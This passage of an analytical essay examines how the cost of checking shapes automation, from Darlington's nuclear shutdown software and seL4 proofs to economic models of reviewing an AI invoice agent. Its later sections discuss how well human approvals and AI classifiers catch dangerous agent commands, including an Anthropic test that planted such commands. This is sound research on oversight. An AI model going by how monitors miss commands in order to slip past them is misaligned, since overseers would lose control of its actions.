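The developers had finished the software and tested it extensively before anyone planned how to prove it correct. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the proof for the utility, gives the software's size as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal. In 1987 the regulator accepted that the software worked but did not think it was well engineered. Many of the design documents did not exist. The utility tried one method of verification, but the regulator found it inadequate and hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who devised a four-step procedure.

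1. The utility and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in tables that match conditions to outputs.
2. A team of analysts worked from the code and wrote similar tables for every subprogram, giving its outputs in terms of its inputs alone.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables, and investigated each mathematical difference to see whether it changed the system's behaviour.
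4. The analysts presented the results to the regulator at a meeting that an independent consultant chaired.

They did nearly all of this by hand. One sample of 433 lines, only 34 of them executable, needed about 21 pages of tables, and the complete set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

Kelly estimates the cost of the check as 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, which seems to mean 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, or about $18 million. The station had cost at least $8 billion to build, and interest at 8% came to about $1.8 million a day, so the check cost about as much as ten days' interest. Kelly uses this comparison to explain the utility's "reluctant" agreement, since the check was affordable as long as it did not hold up the licence. But Wassyng and colleagues report that approval came late and that the delay was extremely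 costly. Delay was probably the larger part of Darlington's assurance cost, since more than ten days of it would cost more than the analysts.

In 1990 the regulator granted a conditional licence. It was satisfied that the systems would work safely, but it allowed no changes to them because it saw no easy way to judge altered software without repeating the entire procedure. It also gave the utility several years to redesign both systems so that engineers could maintain them. The National Research Council committee later warned that developers can seldom afford to add evidence to a finished system. Darlington's owner could afford it, at roughly 0.2% of the station's cost, but the evidence applied only to the unaltered software.

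### A redesign for cheaper checking

The utility and the manufacturer planned the redesign's development around the checks that would follow. They began with the problem that had kept the first version from being changed. Developers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each one to a single module, so that a later change would affect as little else as possible. They specified constants as ranges and proved their results for the whole range, so an engineer could later alter a value within it without a new proof. Similarly, a firm that gathered evidence for every payment ceiling up to £1,000 for its invoice agent could later raise the limit from £500 to £800 without starting again.

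Each subprogram also had to read all its inputs first, then do its calculations, then produce output. This order matters because some inputs, such as a timer, change while the program runs. A subprogram that reads the timer twice may get two different values, and an analyst has to consider every combination. Reading the timer once and storing the value makes the output depend on one fixed set of inputs, so a table can describe the subprogram's behavior. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) say in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that some parts might have been impossible to verify without this rule.

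The original analysts had compared the code almost directly with the requirements, a large and complicated step. In the redesign, engineers compared the design with the requirements and then the code with the design. They divided the first comparison into more than 200 blocks, and a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) handled about 70% of them. It could repeat those proofs overnight after any change, and engineers could see from the failed proofs what the change had affected. The tools saved less work than this suggests, because the regulator would not rely on a tool that might contain an undetected fault, so people also did by hand everything the tools had done.

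The regulator also reduced its own work. It had followed the new process as it developed and agreed with it in principle, so it examined only a slice of the finished system in detail. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to do all the work properly. The audit was mainly a check on the people and the process, because a sample of this kind is good at exposing careless work but poor at finding a single fault. If a tenth of 200 blocks were faulty, 27 blocks chosen at random would include a faulty one about 95% of the time. If only one block were faulty, the same sample would miss it about 86% of the time.

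Wassyng and colleagues, who took part in the work, judge the new method much more effective than the old one but give no figure for the cost of the redesign. The argument that the redesign made checking cheaper rests on how the changes work, which is easy to follow, rather than on a comparison of costs.

### "No increase in safety"

Kelly says that the original exercise cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". In his view, the analysts concentrated on whether the code met its requirements, neglected whether it met its objectives, and ignored real issues such as the compiler and the timing.

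Part of this disagreement is about what the money was for. If the software was already safe, checking it could only give the regulator good reason to trust it. Kelly concludes, "Correctness is not enough. You must demonstrate correctness." His complaint about the compiler and the timing is harder to answer, because a proof that leaves them out also gives less reason for confidence. According to Lawford and Wassyng, even in the redesign engineers verified real-time behaviour by hand, because the budget did not cover tools for it and the regulator did not ask for them.

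The redesigned software still trips the reactor without human approval, so neither the cost nor the dispute affected the systems' autonomy. The regulator's demand for software that people could check and maintain concerned its structure, and requiring an operator to approve each trip would have added another component to assure.

The task also suited full automation. The main computer in one of the redesigned systems has 84 inputs and 27 outputs, and it only has to decide whether to stop the reactor. A needless stop is expensive, because other power stations must burn coal or gas to replace the electricity, but it leaves the reactor in a safe state. A separate computer runs the reactor day to day, and Wassyng and colleagues think safety could not have been guaranteed if the regulator had not insisted on this separation. The shutdown system is in effect a runtime monitor with full authority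 to stop a process that another computer runs.

At Darlington, the cost of assurance changed the modules, the documents, the order of operations and the regulator's own methods, but not the level of autonomy. A survey that recorded only autonomy levels would have found no effect.

### Five grades of evidence in aviation

Civil aviation's levels A to E come from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Engineers assess the consequences of failure for the aircraft before development starts, and the result determines how rigorously they must develop and test each piece of software. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes the levels as a way to make assurance cost-effective. At the higher levels, more of the checks must be independent. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that someone other than the author of the work must carry out an independent check.

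Published costs for the levels are scarce. The estimates in the table come from Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a paper for the consultancy AFuzion.

| Level | Main demands | Estimated software cost |
|---|---|---|
| E (least critical) | No objectives | No addition |
| D | Plans, requirements and reviews; tests of all high-level requirements | 15% above ordinary commercial software |
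| C | Tests of detailed requirements as well; tests that run every statement in the code | 35% more effort than level D |
| B | Tests that also follow every branch in the code; more independent review | Somewhat more than level C |
| A (failure could destroy the aircraft) | The most objectives | Slightly more than level B |

These figures are a rough guide at best. AFuzion sells training in how to reduce the costs, and the numbers are not very consistent. Adding 15% and then 35% makes level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software, but Hilderman says elsewhere that the standard adds 25% to 40%. His account of where the costs rise is more plausible because he ties it to particular tasks. The largest increase is between D and C, where testers have to start examining the detailed design and the code. Level A requires a hundred times the reliability of level B, but the software costs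 hardly more because most of the extra reliability has to come from duplicate hardware.

Autonomy can indirectly affect the assurance level software needs under DO-178C, although the standard does not grade autonomy itself. If software suggests a route and the pilot decides whether to fly it, a bad suggestion may do less harm than if the software flew the aircraft. The designer might then need only level C evidence instead of level A. This gives designers a reason to keep a pilot in charge, but a legitimate one only if pilots would notice bad suggestions.

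### What a proof costs per line

The effort a proof takes is much better documented for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another. Designers need something of this kind to isolate a critical component. The developers of seL4 proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

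The kernel and its proof together cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team repeating the work for a new kernel would need eight person-years, or $127 a line. A standard costing model predicts four person-years for a similar kernel with no assurance, so the proof would double the effort. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at the second-highest grade of the Common Criteria, an international security scheme. That grade requires less than they proved.

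Kelly's estimate for Darlington is about $900 a line for the check alone. The comparison is loose, because the two projects are some 20 years apart and their lines may have been counted differently. But it fits what the National Research Council committee would expect, which is that proof costs more when it comes after the design.

The seL4 team reduced the work of proof partly by changing the kernel it was verifying. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the kernel's specifications, roughly half to correct faults and the rest to make verification easier. Later changes also took a lot of work to verify. A small optimisation that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify, and a redesign of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, took nine person-months of proof work. The programmers therefore discussed changes with the verification team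 before adopting them.

The seL4 team also gave up speed. When a device interrupts the kernel, seL4 may take 481 microseconds to respond in the worst case. The team thought about 60 microseconds was possible if it dropped the requirement for proof. The faster kernel would have to be able to pause in the middle of many complex operations, and each pause would add conditions that were mostly "hard and costly to prove". The team knew how to build it but accepted the slower response for the time being because of the cost of proof, although some real-time systems cannot tolerate the delay.

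### When autonomy itself gave way

At Darlington and in seL4, engineers kept the automation and gave up something they valued less. In the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), chief scientist Werner Dahm describes the opposite outcome. He considered autonomous systems the greatest opportunity of the next two decades, in part because they could reduce manpower costs. He also thought that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could not verify them, so the Air Force could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy. A highly adaptive system can meet so many different inputs that testers could try only an insignificant fraction of them. The Air Force's published summary calls such systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods".

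This is close to what the descriptive claim predicts. The benefits were large and, by Dahm's account, the capability existed, so missing evidence kept autonomy low. But Dahm was giving a general judgement, which the report explicitly distinguishes from the Air Force's official position, and he was arguing for more research on verification. He was also describing a lack of methods, which is not quite the same as methods costing too much. An undated Pentagon web page, Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, does mention "prohibitive costs" if testers tried to cover everything. However, it repeats Dahm's judgement about low autonomy almost word for word, so it is hardly independent evidence.

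Dahm also warned that adversaries might field systems with far more autonomy because they would not insist on certifying them. If he was right, two forces with the same technology and the same verification problem would choose different levels of autonomy. The cost of evidence would then limit autonomy only where someone required that evidence before fielding a system.

The problem was still unsolved eight years later, when *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) reviewed the research for the US Department of Defense. It found that mathematical proof worked only for fairly small systems and could not establish every property that mattered. Any change to a system also risked invalidating its proofs, the same problem that had kept Darlington's first software from being changed. The review also observed that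 AI's most striking successes had come where errors did little harm. That could be because evidence is expensive to produce where errors do serious harm, or simply because people are more careful when more is at stake.

### Rovers that nobody can steer

A signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so people can approve a rover's plan before it sets off but not its movements as it makes them. Stopping for human approval during a drive is so slow that engineers have a strong reason to let the rover drive autonomously.

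NASA's Mars rovers have increasingly driven themselves. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has covered more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav, software that maps hazards and steers around them while the rover moves. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity drove about 5% of their distance autonomously, according to *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), from the rovers' operator, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. AutoNav's task remains narrow, because people still choose the waypoints it steers between. The rise in autonomy is by itself weak evidence about assurance, because the technology improved enormously over the same period. NASA's first rover, Sojourner, judged the ground ahead from 20 measurement points, while Perseverance uses 600,000 each time it looks.

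For more than two years after landing, Perseverance carried out its activities at times that people on Earth had fixed in advance. In October 2023 the mission handed scheduling to an onboard planner, which adjusts the schedule to conditions on Mars and to how long each activity really takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), so the rover did less science before October 2023 than it could have done with the planner. The engineers may have spent those years gathering evidence, finishing the software or working on other things, and the dates don't show which. Rovers are therefore weaker evidence than seL4 that verification costs held a design back.

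The first drives planned by an AI model show more clearly the work JPL does to gain confidence in a plan. In December 2025, engineers had Anthropic's model Claude plan two routes for Perseverance, of 210 and 246 metres, by placing the waypoints that human planners normally choose. Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also reviewed the routes, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, images from the ground showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there.

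This review had two advantages that many firms lack. JPL already used the simulation every day to check commands for the rover, so checking Claude's plans probably took little extra work. The reviewers also had information Claude had not seen, which made them less likely to make the same mistakes. Such care is easy to justify when nobody can retrieve the rover. Spirit, for example, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. The engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes, and they don't have to give up the check to save that time.

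### Which projects leave a record

The first-hand accounts of Darlington and seL4 show how the cost of evidence can change a design, but not how often it does. Engineers write papers about hard proofs they completed. A company has little reason to publish that it dropped an automatic feature because the tests would be too expensive, and even less reason to publish that it released one without the tests.

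The best-recorded projects also faced pressures that most software developers do not. A regulator could keep Darlington idle, and the seL4 team had made proof the purpose of its work. Hilderman describes how some avionics firms avoided certification by moving functions out of software and into chips, because the predecessor of DO-178C did not apply to hardware. The cost of assurance changed their designs without making them any easier to assure. Aviation authorities eventually closed the gap with a separate standard for hardware.

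## When checking is worth its price: economic models

The avionics firms that used chips to escape certification saved the cost of producing evidence, while passengers bore much of the added risk. A firm with an invoice agent can face a similar choice. Whether the firm pays for checking depends on the price of a check, the share of errors the check stops, and how much of the remaining loss the firm bears. A small model shows how these quantities interact.

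### Three ways to pay an invoice

Suppose the agent makes a harmful error on a fraction *p* of invoices, and each error costs *L* in total. The firm's loss share is *s*, so it bears *sL*. A review costs *c* and has a catch rate of *d*. A person can instead do the whole task without error for *w*. If the agent costs almost nothing to run, the firm's expected cost per invoice is

- *spL* if the agent pays alone,
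- *c* + *s*(1 − *d*)*pL* if somebody reviews each payment first, and
- *w* if a person does the task.

Review is therefore better than no review when *c* is less than *sdpL*, the firm's share of the losses that review prevents. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements when the firm bears the whole loss.

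The table assumes that the agent errs on 2% of invoices, each error costs £1,000, the reviewer catches half the errors, and a person costs £12 per invoice.

| Firm's loss share | Price of a review | Agent alone | Reviewed agent | Person | Cheapest for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1 | £20 | £11 | £12 | Reviewed agent |
| 100% | £4 | £20 | £14 | £12 | Person |
| 30% | £1 | £6 | £4 | £12 | Reviewed agent |
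| 30% | £4 | £6 | £7 | £12 | Agent alone |

When reviews become more expensive, the firm that bears every loss gives the work back to a person, while the firm that bears 30% drops the review and lets the agent make payments alone. Expensive checking can therefore lower or raise autonomy, depending on the firm's share of the loss. The dividing line here is 60%, the share at which an unreviewed agent costs the firm as much as a person. Review is never the best choice for any firm once it costs more than £6, because it removes only half of the expected loss and so cannot be worth more than half the cost of removing all of it.

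According to the descriptive claim, firms grant less autonomy where checking is more expensive. In this model, that holds only for firms with a loss share above 60%. A survey that included firms on both sides of that threshold might find no relation between checking costs and autonomy, even if every firm had weighed those costs carefully.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The firm in the last row saves £1 per invoice by dropping the review but adds £7 to the losses of others. The total cost is then £20 per invoice, compared with £12 for a person. At £1 per review, the same firm chooses to review, which also has the lowest total cost. Its low share of the losses therefore distorts its choice only when checking is expensive.

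A more accurate agent can even increase the harm. Suppose reviewing an invoice costs £2.50 and the firm bears 30% of losses. At an error rate of 2%, the firm reviews every invoice, and the remaining losses average £10 per invoice. If a new model cuts the error rate to 1.5%, a review saves the firm less than £2.50, so the firm stops reviewing and average losses rise to £15.

False blocks add to the cost of a review. If the clerk holds up one good invoice in ten, at £20 per delay, a £1 review costs about £3 on average. The firm that bears every loss would then do better to give the whole task to a person.

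### Reviewing only some payments

When errors are unrelated to one another, a firm does best to review either every action or none, rather than a random sample, because each review costs the same and prevents the same expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches the same result, then adds a term for errors that spread, as when one unreviewed action supplies the input for the next. The average harm from an unreviewed action then rises with the share of actions left unreviewed, so reviewing only some of them can be best. When harm per action starts at about a third of the price of a review, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%. When it starts at four fifths of the price, the best share is only 8%. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data.

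Sampling also works against a fault that repeats. Suppose an update occasionally makes the agent err in the same way until somebody notices, and that catching one error is enough to get the fault repaired. If the firm reviews a fraction *r* of payments, an average of 1/(*rd*) errors occur before the reviewer catches one. If such a fault arises once in 100,000 payments, the cost per payment is

*rc* + *sL*/(100,000*rd*).

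If each review costs £4, a firm that bears all losses should review about 7% of payments, at an average cost of 57p. A firm that bears 30% of losses should review about 4%. At the 7% rate, about 28 wrong payments go out before anyone catches the fault, so sampling is enough only if the firm can reverse those payments or absorb the losses.

The firm saves more if it can tell risky payments from safe ones. Suppose a tenth of invoices have an 11% chance of error and the rest have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. If a review costs £4, a firm that bears all losses should give the risky tenth to a person and review the agent's work on the rest. Its average cost then falls from £12 to £9.30. A firm that bears only 30% of losses also gives the risky tenth to a person, because this lowers its own costs, and the total cost to everyone falls from £20 to £10.20.

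These savings depend on how well the agent's stated confidence identifies its errors, which Lonkar wants firms to test before they rely on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review may have been better at flagging its own mistakes.

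A reviewer also has to decide how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer decides this when it can look up the figures in another AI system's draft, one line at a time. In almost every review, it checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which a full check would take as much time as it was expected to save. When a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews. Checking all or nothing is optimal only if partial checks are worthless, but in this test they had some value.

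### The clerk's share of the loss

The person who uses the agent usually bears less of the loss than the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs effort against a personal stake in success. The worker's institution has a larger stake but cannot control which option the worker takes.

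In the paper's default example, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. When the task fails, the worker loses 6 units and the institution loses 12. For a worker who spends 2.5 units of effort doing the task by hand, the formulas give the following values.

| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
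| Poor checker: delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Good checker: delegates and checks | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain by delegating, but the institution gains only when the good checker delegates. The poor checker skips checking because they would lose more than they gained by it, not because they are lazy or mistaken about the AI system. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can move a worker abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. A firm could therefore pay for a reviewed agent without the review taking place.

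### Older theories of checking and delegation

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered a lender who must pay for an audit to learn what a borrower has earned. If the lender cannot audit at random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it, since a borrower could profit by making that claim falsely. Similarly, a firm could let its AI agent pay every invoice that matches an order, and check only the agent's requests for an exception. But Townsend's borrower knows the true earnings, while an agent can misread an invoice and so fail to request an exception.

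Bengt Holmström's work on delegation, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, concerns a principal who limits what a better-informed agent may decide instead of checking each decision. The closer their interests are, the wider the limits should be. For the invoice agent, these limits are the operating domain, and the model can be used to set them. Suppose an error costs the full amount of the invoice, a review costs £4, and the other numbers are as before. A firm that bears all losses should let the agent pay invoices alone up to £400, have a clerk review payments between £400 and £800, and have a person handle larger invoices. A firm that bears 30% of losses should set the two limits at about £1,330 and £2,670. Both policies look sensible, but the second lets the agent pay invoices more than three times as large without review.

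Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who applies this tradition to AI agents, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and work at great speed and scale. An occasional audit can deter a dishonest supplier who fears a fine, but it is much less clear that one would deter an AI agent.

### When automation outruns checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one firm to a whole economy. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

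wage × feedback latency ÷ experience,

where feedback latency is the time until the truth comes out. This takes milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when that costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify it when that costs less than their verification budget. The two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

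| Zone | Does automation pay? | Is verification affordable? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices to delivery records |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Judging whether a consultant's advice was worth the fee |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Choosing a business partner for the next 20 years |

Their *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. It can mislead because it ignores how much the two groups overlap. Suppose that out of 100 kinds of task, agents can do 60, people can verify 50, and 30 are in both groups. The gap is 10, but the other 30 kinds that agents can do are in the Runaway Risk Zone. If people learn to verify 20 more kinds that agents cannot do, the gap falls to −10 and the zone still holds 30. Catalini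 and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the size of the zone drives the risk.

High verification costs do not stop firms from deploying agents in this zone. Each firm sets its verification budget to minimise the combined cost of checking and the share of the harm it must pay for. If it pays for almost none of the harm, it spends almost nothing on checking, and it is rational for the firm to deploy without verification, as in the last row of the invoice table. A firm's checks also produce tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free, which gives each firm a further reason to spend too little.

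*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) predicts, by contrast, that firms will be slower to assemble work from separate AI components when the output is expensive to verify. The two predictions are compatible if they concern different loss shares. The paper is about work an organisation must answer for, so the organisation's loss share is presumably high.

### Which steps are assumptions

The result about the firm's budget follows from ordinary cost minimisation. The larger claim, that agents will increasingly do more than humans can check, depends more on the assumptions Catalini and colleagues make. They assume that the cost to automate is inversely proportional to computing power, which guarantees that every task becomes automatable with enough of it. They make verification depend on human experience, and assume that experience shrinks as agents take over the routine work from which juniors learn.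 They also assume that agents drift from human intentions in proportion to the measurability gap. In the example with a gap of −10, their equation would give no drift, even though 30 kinds of task go unverified.

The formula for verification cost is also questionable. A clerk can match an invoice to a delivery record in a minute, even if a fraud by the supplier would take a year to emerge. Catalini and colleagues defend the formula by counting the period in which a verifier remains answerable for the outcome. That is a real cost, but closer to an expected loss than to the price of a check. They also simplify in the opposite direction, by assuming that verified work causes no harm. In the invoice model, the reviewer misses half of the errors, and even a reviewed agent leaves outsiders with £7 of losses per invoice when the firm bears 30% of the total.

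Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that some of its economic theory was for show (Clark, in *Import AI 447*). The paper does leave the full formal treatment of several extensions, including over-deployment, to a later version.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) derives a related result for scientific peer review with fewer assumptions about technology. In this model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambitious papers used to be hard for weak researchers to imitate, and AI makes them easy to imitate. The editor can demand even more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or stop trying to tell strong work from weak. Either way, reviewers establish less knowledge in the same amount of time, so they offer less time. Past some point, making research easier to produce can therefore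 reduce the amount of verified knowledge. This cannot happen if the editor can observe quality directly, so the higher volume of papers does not cause the loss unless quality is hidden. An accounts department that used to recognise forged invoices by their clumsy wording may face the same problem.

### AI systems that check AI systems

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to have a second AI system do the checking when human checking is too expensive, but they call the resulting safety an illusion because the two systems share errors. Their equations represent these shared errors as a penalty that multiplies drift by a number much larger than one. They assume this penalty and do not derive or measure it.

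The invoice model leads to a similar conclusion without a penalty. Suppose an AI check costs 5p and the firm, which bears all losses, believes the check catches half of the errors. The firm then expects to pay £10.05 per invoice, less than under any option in the table. If the check catches only one error in ten, the firm pays an average of £18.05, more than a person would have cost. The check has to catch just over 40% of errors to beat the person, so evidence about the catch rate is more useful to the firm than a cheaper check.

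A small experiment shows how low an AI checker's catch rate can be. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two AI verifiers files of evidence about work on computer networks. Twenty-four files contained a planted defect, such as an out-of-date snapshot, and both verifiers accepted all of them. A simple program rejected all 24, but it was written to detect those kinds of defect. The verifiers also used lightweight models that are no longer current. Because researchers planted the defects, the test does not show that a checker shares the mistakes that the agent it checks makes on its own.

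A firm should also compare checking an agent's work with using a better agent. *Counting the Bandages* reports 20 trials in which a cheaper model drafted work for a reviewer to check, while a stronger model did the same work alone. No errors got through in either arrangement, but the checked one cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Rivals that do not wait

Review also takes time, and a competitor may not wait. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen addresses the proposal to build only "tool" AIs, which give people information and leave the acting to them. Branwen argues that agents will displace these tools, partly because waiting for a person is slow and partly because a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to gather and what to compute, which makes it more capable.

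The first reason fits easily into the invoice model. Suppose a clerk's review costs £1 in wages but takes so long that the firm loses an early-payment discount worth £3 on the average invoice. The review then costs £4 in total, so a firm that bears 30% of losses stops doing it.

Competition can then put pressure on firms that prefer to be careful. In a hypothetical market, several companies process invoices for others and bear 30% of losses. A company that lets its agent pay invoices without review breaks even at £6 per invoice. A rival that reviews every payment needs £7, and one that avoids errors by using people needs £12. If customers cannot see the difference in care, the careful firms lose business. For this reason, Catalini doubts that limits confining AI to assisting human workers would hold, according to Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI*. Catalini and colleagues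 describe a similar race between countries, in which each cares about its lead and any that pauses for safety falls behind. This result also assumes that safety work slows progress in capability.

Competition can also work against autonomy. If the same companies bore every loss and reviews cost £1, the reviewed agent would cost £11 and the unreviewed one £20, so the firm that skipped reviews would lose business. In this model, competition strengthens whichever choice the loss share already favours. Branwen's second reason does not depend on the loss share, and if it is right, agents will keep gaining on tools even where deployers pay for all the agents' errors.

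### Reputation, liability and cheaper checks

A careless firm may also lose customers, which in the model acts like a higher loss share. The firm that bears 30% will pay £4 for a review once an error costs it £400 on average instead of £300. If people trace one error in five back to the firm, each traced error has to cost it an extra £500 in lost business to make up the difference. That seems plausible for a wrong payment, which the supplier soon notices, but less so for leaked bank details, because the victim may never learn who leaked them. Liability raises the loss share directly, but it too works only if someone can trace the harm.

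Another reply is that automated checks are getting cheaper. If the cost of a review falls from £4 to a few pence and reviews still catch half of the errors, both firms in the table choose a reviewed agent. Because a machine does the reviewing, neither firm's agent has to wait for a person.

Developing such a check can still be expensive. If an automatic check for invoices costs £30,000 to build and validate, a firm that bears all losses needs more than 15,000 invoices before the checked agent becomes cheaper than a person. A large firm reaches that number quickly, and a vendor can spread the cost over many customers. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory analyser, which a laboratory validates once against reference standards and then uses without rechecking each result. Validating a tool once makes sense only if its task stays the same, but an agent that does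 research receives a new task each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes comprehensive testing of agents that take many steps as too expensive for most deployers, and therefore recommends that people supervise these agents as they work.

Easier checking does not necessarily free people from the work. In the model of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), it reduces the human effort that each piece of work needs, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the amount of work as long as part of the work is new to the agent.

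### Are easily checked tasks automated first?

If the effort of checking affects adoption, agents should have spread first where their work is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code came first, since people can judge the output in seconds. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the fact, and these uses may have come first because models could already handle them.

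Software development provides a more systematic test. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of AI agents in software work and concluded that the ease of verifying output was the main factor enabling the agents' use. Agents were most mature in testing, deployment and maintenance, where a program can show whether the result works, and least mature in early stages, such as deciding what to build. However, only 13 of the studies took place in industry, and few of those concerned writing code, although tests can check code too. The review notes that testing is also slow and labour-intensive, which would make it attractive to automate regardless of how easy it was to check.

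Capability is even harder to separate out. Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score, so a task that software can score is easier to learn as well as easier to check. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 894 occupations by how well they suit this kind of training, and data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks are near the top. One common factor accounts for 69% of the variation across its eight criteria, so occupations with easily verified output tend to score well on the other criteria too. If agents take over payroll before strategy, the reason may be that firms can easily check the work, or that developers could easily score it during training. The ratings also don't measure what firms have let AI do.

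Studies of actual adoption have so far tested other explanations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which uses the configuration files of AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, finds that adoption in an occupation depends more on whether current tools can handle the tasks than on wages or education. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain almost 60% of the variation in adoption between occupations with an index that compares the productivity and cost of AI with those of workers. An index of what AI can do explains only 14%. This gives some support to the view that costs matter, but they infer the cost of using AI partly from adoption itself, so anything that discourages use, such as checking, training or a clumsy interface, raises the inferred cost.

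Whether a firm automates a task may also depend on the tasks next to it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the steps AI carries out tend to be adjacent, forming what they call chains, and that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. A firm may therefore automate a step that is hard to check because the steps on either side are already automated. Checking costs could contribute to this clustering, since a firm that reviews only the end of a chain needs only one check instead of several. Firms would also cluster AI steps if they simply wanted fewer handovers between people and machines.

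## Experiments on what human approval is worth

A firm that cannot afford to test its invoice agent thoroughly can have a clerk approve each payment instead. Whether this saves money depends on the share of harmful errors the clerk catches, which is assumed to be half in the invoice model. If a review costs £1 and the firm bears every loss, a reviewed agent is cheaper than a person doing the whole task only if the clerk stops at least 45% of harmful errors. Several recent experiments measured how often people stop such errors.

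### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead, using an AI model to sort actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares user approval with the classifier.

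A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

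The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier therefore missed 116 commands, and testers caught about 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier caught. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

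The trial has several limits. The testers were not protecting their own code, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might look harder. They judged only single commands in the middle of other work. The fall over a session may have causes besides fatigue, since people who approve quickly probably reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The dangerous commands were planted, and Anthropic sells the automated check that did better. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts wear people down, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attack. These limits could narrow the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they would have to be very serious to close it for prompts of this kind.

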